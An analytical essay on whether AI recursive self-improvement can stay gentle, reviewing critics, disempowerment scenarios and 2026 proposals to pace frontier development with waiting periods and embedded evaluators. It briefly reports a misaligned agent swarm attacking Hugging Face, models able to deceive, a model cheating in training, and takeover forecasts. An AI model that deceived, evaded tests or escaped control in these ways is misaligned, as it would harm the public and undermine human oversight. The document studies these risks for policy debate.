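Anthropic's June report applies the same reasoning to full recursive self-improvement, arguing that bottlenecks would still set the pace most people feel, even if the laboratory "runs at the speed of compute". However intelligent AI becomes, an election can't be held sooner than the constitution allows, and strangers can't become old friends in a weekend.

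Altman could cite the slowness of institutions as support for a gentle transition, but Anthropic doesn't offer it as a comfort. It describes a collision between AI that improves ever faster and a world of human relationships and governments, and says it cannot predict the result. One of its examples shows why slow institutions may not make life gentler. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find weaknesses in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. The people responsible for the software could not fix the flaws as fast as Claude found them, and an attacker with a similar model could exploit flaws that were still waiting to be fixed.

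Bottlenecks slow protection as well as change. A new drug must go through years of trials before it can help anyone, while attackers can launch a cyberattack without anyone's approval. If AI speeds up both attack and defence, bottlenecks may delay the benefits more than the harm.

#### Slow adoption

The best-developed argument that slowness could make the transition gentle comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes their warning that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". They reject both utopian and dystopian visions because they think these treat AI as a separate species. In his slides on their work, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects will come "over decades" and that, in work, "everything will change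 yet mostly stay the same".

They divide progress into several steps, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out. Somebody invents a method, such as a new way to train AI. Companies turn it into products, and people and firms choose to use them. Finally, organizations, laws and social norms change to suit the new tools. The invention can happen quickly, but the later steps take much longer. The publisher Tim O'Reilly finds this persuasive and says adoption determines the pace of technological change, as it did for electricity, cars and the internet.

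The argument from slow adoption is strong for the wider economy. It applies to the research loop only to the extent that AI progress relies on practical use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect researchers to learn from what happens when people use their inventions, so slow adoption would eventually slow the research too. Second Thoughts contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

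Anthropic's figures support the idea that a laboratory can move ahead without the rest of the world. In little more than a year, Claude went from writing almost none of the company's merged code to writing most of it. An AI company can use its own model for research without first persuading hospitals or banks to change. The self-improvement loop needs adoption in only one industry, whose workers are unusually keen on the technology.

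oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that safety-critical fields adopt new technology slowly and that tests of AI do not always measure its practical usefulness. But she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor then understate AI's impact after promising not to. Their evidence comes from technologies that did not help to invent their own replacements, so it says little about what a research loop might do.

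### Four possible transitions

The research loop and the three kinds of gentleness can combine in many ways. Four cases show when Altman's two claims are compatible and when they aren't.

#### A weak loop with steady progress

Suppose AI remains an assistant that roughly doubles the speed of AI research, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, and the gain then levels off because people still do the hardest work. Capability would keep rising at a steady pace. Developers would have time to test each model, and the public would see most of what is happening.

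A transition like this could be gentle in all three senses, but it would not be painless. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI never improves again, because a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. Some of the other 900 would need new jobs.

Altman's two claims, that a larval form of self-improvement exists and that life remains manageable, are easiest to reconcile if self-improvement stays larval. But "singularity" is then an odd name for the result, which would look much like the ordinary technological change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

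#### A fast laboratory in a slow world

Suppose AI does most of the research at a few companies while everybody else adopts it slowly. Daily life changes only as fast as the bottlenecks allow, so the transition feels gradual and bearable. Meanwhile, the most capable systems move further ahead of what the public knows.

The gap in capability between the AI systems institutions are prepared for and the latest ones can grow even if the lag in time stays constant. Suppose institutions are always two years behind the laboratories. If AI capability doubles every four months, institutions are prepared for systems with one sixty-fourth of the capability of the latest ones. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to two months, the same lag leaves them prepared for systems with about one four-thousandth of that capability.

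Companies may also keep their best systems to themselves. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by prinz, expects laboratories to hold back some of their models' AI research abilities so that competitors cannot use them. Outsiders would then see the least of the systems that drive the self-improvement loop.

Such a transition might stay bearable for years and then very quickly become hard to bear, for example if a company releases the AI it has developed or a rival steals it. Correcting mistakes would depend on the few people who knew what was happening inside the laboratory, and slow change outside it would do little to help.

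#### A strong loop with aligned AI

In the third case, the loop leads to full RSI, but developers have solved alignment first, as Altman's path requires. Capability might rise extremely fast, but the systems would still respect laws and wait for people's consent, so they might hold back changes society was not ready for. They could also help society adjust. Anthropic suggests that more powerful AI might develop new ways for people to coordinate.

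This transition could be bearable and correctable without being gradual. If aligned AI manages the pace, limits the harm and repairs the damage, then almost everything reassuring in Altman's essay follows from the first step, solving alignment, and Altman gives no method for doing that.

Mowshowitz also thinks the two steps are hard to reconcile. An AI system that serves the collective interest, as the first step requires, must sometimes refuse what its user wants, yet Altman also wants users to have a lot of freedom, within limits that society decides. Mowshowitz asks who would decide those limits, and why anyone with that power would voluntarily share it.

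Critics also dispute Altman's example of misalignment, the social media feed. Mowshowitz quotes the AI forecaster Eli Lifland, who worries more that developers will be unable to align superintelligence with any goal. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, replied that Altman's target doesn't seem wrong, though he considers Altman wildly optimistic about reaching it. Mowshowitz adds that everybody already knows how to build a feed that serves its users better, and why companies don't. Feeds are therefore a poor model for aligning superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to do.

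#### A comfortable loss of influence

The fourth case is gradual and, at least at first, bearable, but not correctable. Kulveit and colleagues call it gradual disempowerment. It doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, a rebellious AI or even a strong research loop, though a stronger loop would bring it sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that these systems need people to function. Wages account for about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending for about 70%. Businesses supply what people want largely because people have earned the money to pay for it. States have also needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

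If AI can do the work, this dependence fades. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that leaves decisions to AI. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each step can make sense to whoever takes it, and the economy might grow quickly throughout. People could live well on investments or a basic income while their influence over economic decisions shrank towards nothing.

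Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They fear that it could become absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that even basic necessities became too expensive. By then, people could do little to correct the problem through strikes or boycotts, because nobody would need their labour and consumers would account for a tiny share of spending.

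Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because it could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner wanted. That is a serious problem for Altman's path, which relies on alignment and wide access. Mowshowitz asks how a world with widely distributed superintelligence would avoid this outcome. Wide access spreads the benefits, but it also means that every company and government has a reason to replace people.

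There is little direct evidence that the process has begun. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of US output had stayed close to 60% for over a century, and their argument is about what would happen if it fell. But that stability does not show that governments would keep serving people they did not need.

#### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many kinds of feedback that worsen disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, forming movements and fighting back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people may decline to walk through.

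Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance harder the longer people waited. Jedlička is probably right that people would resist at some point. But in this case the bearable pace makes the mistake harder to correct, because a comfortable transition would give people little reason to resist early, while they still had the power to succeed.

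If resistance did come in time, the transition might be correctable but no longer gentle in the other senses. Jedlička predicts conflict, reversals and sudden shifts. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people's expectation of superintelligence, perhaps before any superintelligence exists. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers make a bank fail by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. An essay in which the head of a leading AI company announces that the takeoff has started could add to such expectations, even if its title describes the change as gentle.

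#### The three forms of the loop compared

Taken together, the cases suggest rough judgements about each form of the loop:

| Form of the loop | Gradual? | Bearable? | Correctable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted research | Likely, because human work limits the pace | Likely for most people, but hard for those who lose their jobs | Likely for faults in a model, less so for a slow loss of influence |
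| Delegated research | Possible, though the steps between models may grow | Possible while the wider world adopts AI slowly | Only if people keep enough time and skill to check the work |
| Full RSI | Doubtful, unless falling returns or scarce hardware hold it back | Doubtful, unless aligned AI helps people adjust | Only if developers have solved alignment beforehand |

When Altman admitted in 2025 that a larval loop had begun, he was describing assisted research, which could well be gentle. But his promise of gentleness is about the 2030s, when he imagines that people might solve high-energy physics in one year and begin to colonize space in the next. Assisted research would be unlikely to produce discoveries at that rate, so his promise probably depends on one of the stronger forms of the loop, even though his evidence for gentleness comes from the weakest.

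### The argument over the title

Mowshowitz thinks Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be. He agrees with Altman that the takeoff may have started, but calls the present the "calm before the storm". He thinks the lack of upheaval so far is weak evidence that the transition will be gentle, because the world would not become strange until superintelligence was built, even if we were close to building it.

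Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* is friendlier to the essay but reaches a similar conclusion about its purpose. It describes the essay as a serious piece meant to inform and persuade, with a title suggesting that superintelligence will be "big but manageable and even mundane". It also notes that the forecast depends on several feedback loops running at the same time. This is a problem for the essay's title, because those loops could make the change hard to manage.

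prinz thinks that most readers misunderstood the word "takeoff". They assumed that Altman meant the generally fast progress of AI. prinz believes he meant something specific, OpenAI's plan to automate AI research, which began with its coding agent Codex. OpenAI released Codex on 16 May 2025, less than four weeks before Altman's essay. It had added self-improvement to the list of risks it tracks that April. prinz also points out that OpenAI's target dates fit a three-year plan starting in March 2025, with the research intern due exactly halfway through and the automated researcher at the end.

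This evidence is circumstantial, and one piece doesn't quite fit. prinz quotes Pachocki as saying in September 2025 that an automated researcher had been the goal of OpenAI's research "for a couple years now", which would mean the plan began well before March. But an earlier start would strengthen prinz's main point, because Altman would then have known when he wrote the essay that his company intended to go far beyond assisted research. He didn't mention such a plan there, so readers could not have taken it into account when they judged whether the singularity would be gentle.

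Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the word "singularity" in Altman's title, because they don't expect one. They do expect much of what would make the transition gentle, including slow effects and institutions with time to respond, but they don't think this will happen without effort. Narayanan writes in his slides that there is "work to do" on catastrophic risks, although he thinks the world is on track, and he advises governments to make society more resilient and help useful AI spread.

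Altman's essay contains much less advice of this kind. The commentator Matt Yglesias wished Altman would name the policy ideas that a richer world could supposedly afford. Mowshowitz partly defends the omission, arguing that anyone who proposes painful trade-offs before they are unavoidable will be attacked for it. But he also doubts that people could enforce a new social contract once the most capable agents were AI systems. He thinks that a rich elite might treat everyone else well, but that nothing would force it to. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about governments that no longer need their citizens' work.

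Mowshowitz finds it hard not to read Altman's closing wish as a request to be left alone by regulators. That reading was more plausible in June 2025 than a year later, when OpenAI was asking for regulation and Altman wanted a way to slow frontier development. There would be little need for a way to slow the transition if it were certain to be gentle.

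## Slowing the loop to keep the transition manageable

By the end of November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both held that the transition would stay orderly only if somebody limited its speed. On this view, companies and governments have to keep the research loop slow enough for safety work to keep pace.

Anthropic came to this position in stages. In June, it wrote that full recursive self-improvement would make it much more important to secure, monitor and shape AI systems. Semafor quoted its conclusion that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The offer was conditional, and Tech Trenches argued that Anthropic would never have to keep it, because it required every rival to slow down too and one would always refuse. A critic quoted in Scientific American said, "Elon Musk would never slow down." At the end of August, Anthropic called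 for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Gizmodo found this hedged, and thought such calls made the companies look like champions of safety without obliging them to do much.

By then, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and Pachocki signed it and that their companies endorsed it within hours. Pachocki went further in his essay of 6 September, where he committed OpenAI to holding back on its own when necessary.

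"Pacing" is meant to be milder than pausing. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a comment by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, that compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. In his comparison, pacing means keeping the brakes working and not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least until somebody knows how to turn the engine off.

### What Amodei wants the time for

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Two things had convinced him: the faster progress he attributed to the research loop, and the attack on Hugging Face. He argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. The two reasons reinforce each other,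 because a stronger loop leaves less time before a misaligned swarm becomes dangerous.

He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-level access so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine both its training process and its finished models. Some bank supervisors already work inside the banks they oversee in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, so governments might have to grant exemptions, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China,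 while allowing for the chance that the other side cheats.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, so researchers can learn from them. If slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, he writes, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. NDTV Profit lists four uses for the time:

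- better monitoring, sandboxes and training environments
- research on alignment
- interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model
- tests that powerful models cannot evade.

Amodei also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI.

This answer is more specific than most calls for delay, but the year or two is a judgement about how fast safety research can go. Anthropic's August experiment supports that judgement only for faults that agents can easily measure.

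### What Altman's agreement does to his promise

Altman was considering a slowdown before Amodei's essay appeared. A day earlier, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. After the essay, Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

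Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out their proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In a post the same day, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

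None of this directly contradicts the 2025 essay. Altman never wrote that the transition would be manageable without effort, and he wanted developers to solve alignment before making superintelligence widely available. But he and Brockman now say that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Alignment, the first step of the 2025 path, is therefore no longer enough without a limit on capability.

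Such a limit is hard to reconcile with the pace of discovery Altman imagined for the 2030s. Reaching that pace would probably require help from systems far beyond human ability, which he now wants to restrict until people can control them. He also doesn't say where to set the limit, and calls it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. In June 2025, Altman forecast that living through the singularity would probably feel manageable. By November 2026, he was describing work that somebody would have to do to keep it manageable, and OpenAI was saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

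### The November proposals

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* appeared on the same day as OpenAI's text. It turns the September plan into an outline for US legislation with five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, not only when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
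2. Government testers or licensed outsiders test the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the laboratories.
4. A speed limit prevents full RSI.
5. A company may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

This is much stricter than the blueprint OpenAI published in June, under which a federal institute could test models but not stop them. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks, whereas Amodei would let states go further in most areas. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

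Under the speed limit, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei presents this as a way to draw a line through a broad range of activities. They range from mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, for which AI companies have used models for years, to full RSI, which he calls "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

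Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

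Anthropic also postponed pretraining (the large first training run) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company says staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to safety and security, and that more than 100 others, including some of the most senior, were following.

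### How much a waiting period slows the loop

If a new model had to wait 14 days before it could help build the next, and everything else took no time, a company could produce at most 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 90-day wait about four. If each generation doubled efficiency, four generations would multiply it by 16, and 26 would multiply it by about 67 million.

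In practice a generation takes time anyway, and the effect of the wait depends on how much. If a generation takes g days and the wait adds w, the number of generations a year falls by a fraction w / (g + w):

| Length of a generation without the wait | Reduction with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 60 days | 19% | 50% | 60% |
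| 10 days | 58% | 86% | 90% |

If each generation takes 60 days, a company would produce about six models a year with no wait, about five with the short wait, and between two and three with the longest.

The table also shows that a fixed wait has little effect on a slow loop and a large effect on a fast one. This is the idea's best feature, because it restrains an explosion much more than ordinary progress. The wait also sets a minimum length for each generation, which rules out the ever shorter intervals of the growth model.

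Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The comparison slightly overstates what a wait can do. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so fewer go on to produce others, and it can shut the reaction down. A wait delays each AI generation's contribution to the next but leaves it roughly as large. It is closer to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor, which gave him minutes instead of fractions of a second. A loop strong enough to sustain itself would keep growing under a 90-day wait, although people would have more time to decide whether to stop it.

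#### Older models keep working

The table overstates the effect because it assumes that all research stops during the wait. Researchers would carry on with the previous model and lose only the difference in speed between the two. Suppose the new model would make research twice as fast. In 60 days, a laboratory using the old model would do work that would take 30 days with the new one, so it would lose 30 days. If the new model made research only 10% faster, the laboratory would lose less than six days.

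Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waiting period in a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two he wants.

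Lengthening the wait for each model from 14 to 60 days delayed superintelligence by 89 days, or a little under two days for each day added. If that rate held, a 90-day wait would delay it by about six months, and delaying it by a full year would require a wait of about six months per model. These figures come from one takeoff model and depend on its assumptions. But the basic reason the delays are this short is hard to dispute, since an older model that is only slightly behind can do almost the same work.

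### Whether the proposals go far enough

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is so short that it hardly counts. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of RSI and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so the waits would total 84 days. He calls this total optimistic. Gould and Bostock calculate less than half of it, because his figure assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

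Amodei can reply that 14 days is an experiment and that he wants the law to require much more. By Häggström's count, a 90-day wait would gain about a year and a half. A short wait also lets a company find out what breaks when it holds a model back, and gives its safety teams first use of the new model. Judging by the August experiment, a capable agent could attempt a good deal of alignment work in two weeks. But a six-week test would still finish long after the new model had started work on its successor.

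Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. Amodei answers that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, reviewing the essay, sees no explanation of why Amodei believes people can build powerful AI safely, or of how he would notice that he was wrong.

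Others share Häggström's doubts about the scale. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as competition allowed. Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff many people in the field use, also called for a pause in November, until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

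The disagreement depends on how long alignment will take. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a large difference, the longer waits he proposes are the right kind of measure but too weak by a factor of two or more. Waiting a few months per model would not be enough if Lifland is right.

### Checking and defining the limit

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Its share sale filing of 26 October gives some reason to believe in the delay, because it had already disclosed one of "more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts this, but notes that the delay presented in November as leadership on safety had appeared in October as a risk to investors.

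The 14-day rule is harder to check, because it depends on what researchers mean to achieve. Developing a better way to catch a model cheating in training is safety research, but it may also produce a more capable model. Safety and capability research require such similar skills that a company could in good faith classify a lot of useful capability research as exempt.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, which he calls the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. They could read internal plans and see which model did what. But Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic shows how this can keep information from the public. Mowshowitz also doubts that risk reports and tests will have "teeth" unless the law specifies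 who judges them.

A legal wait would also be hard to define. It applies to a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might release its improvements in steps too small to count, or keep training an existing model instead of starting a new one. Legislators would need a measure of capability that companies cannot easily game. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, along with other tests. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, and lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number, but a model could become better at running experiments without getting much better at predicting text.

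According to *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak's plan for keeping people in control works only if somebody limits how fast AI advances, but he has no good method for choosing or enforcing that limit.

#### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic also may not keep its word. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company gave up one of its best-known commitments, to pause model development when safety lagged behind capability. Nine months later, it asked for credit for a six-week delay.

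In Anthropic's favour, its November delay, unlike its June offer, did not depend on what rivals did. The delay was also a sacrifice, although the company had made a larger one before. Tech Trenches recalls Amodei's statement that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But a company that has changed its promises once can do so again, and Amodei describes the new steps as experiments. This objection is best read as support for his main proposal. He himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and a legally required wait would bind Anthropic too.

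### What rivals and China would gain

A company that waits alone gives its rivals time. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker noted that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came at a "real competitive cost".

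Amodei replies that good practices spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit embedded evaluators. But a company gives up much less by letting in evaluators than by holding back a model. He also concedes that this strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. A law would solve the problem among American companies because all of them would have to wait.

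A US slowdown would not bind China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. They learn from American models by training on their outputs, copying proven methods and reading about promising techniques. If American laboratories slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy, so they slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting how American companies do research, for instance by limiting the use of AI in it, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

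By these figures, the United States could wait 60 days and stay ahead. A delay of about four months would still leave it two or three months ahead, even if China did not slow down. The year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up the lead, unless China slowed greatly without American models to copy. A slowdown that long therefore needs his third step, an agreement with China, which he expects to be hard to verify.

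### Incumbents and the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that rules for frontier laboratories favour companies that can afford many lawyers, and that these companies would write the rules and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never explains how to keep the regulators honest, though they would have the power to shut it down.

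Amodei had answered the first charge in August, when he told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or little spending on training. The waiting period fits this description better than the other principles do, because it holds back whoever has just built the most capable model and gives those behind time to catch up. But a small company that reached the frontier would have to pay for audits and risk assessments just when it became a serious competitor.

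The second charge is harder to dismiss. An agency that could extend the wait at its own discretion, or block internal training, would have great power over a few very valuable companies. It might favour one of them or yield to political pressure. Leaving the companies to police themselves has the same weakness, though, since their executives would hold that power and also profit from misusing it.

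### The cost of delay

Slowing AI also delays whatever good it would do. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. If advanced AI would eventually save ten million lives a year, a delay of 126 days would mean about 3.5 million more deaths. Better models may also help defend against attacks by other AI, so a delay could leave people exposed for longer.

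The usual answer is that a delay is temporary and a catastrophe may not be. With eight billion people alive, a delay that led to 3.5 million deaths would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.05 percentage points. People who consider extinction plausible will readily accept that tradeoff, but those who share Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion may think the delay lowers the risk by much less, or not at all, and will count only the lives lost.

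A waiting period would give up fewer of AI's benefits than a pause would. It would restrict only the use of a new model for research towards more capable AI, so doctors and scientists could use the model from the first day if it passed its safety tests. Anthropic's hold on general releases, by contrast, keeps the newest models from people who might benefit while the company continues to use them itself.
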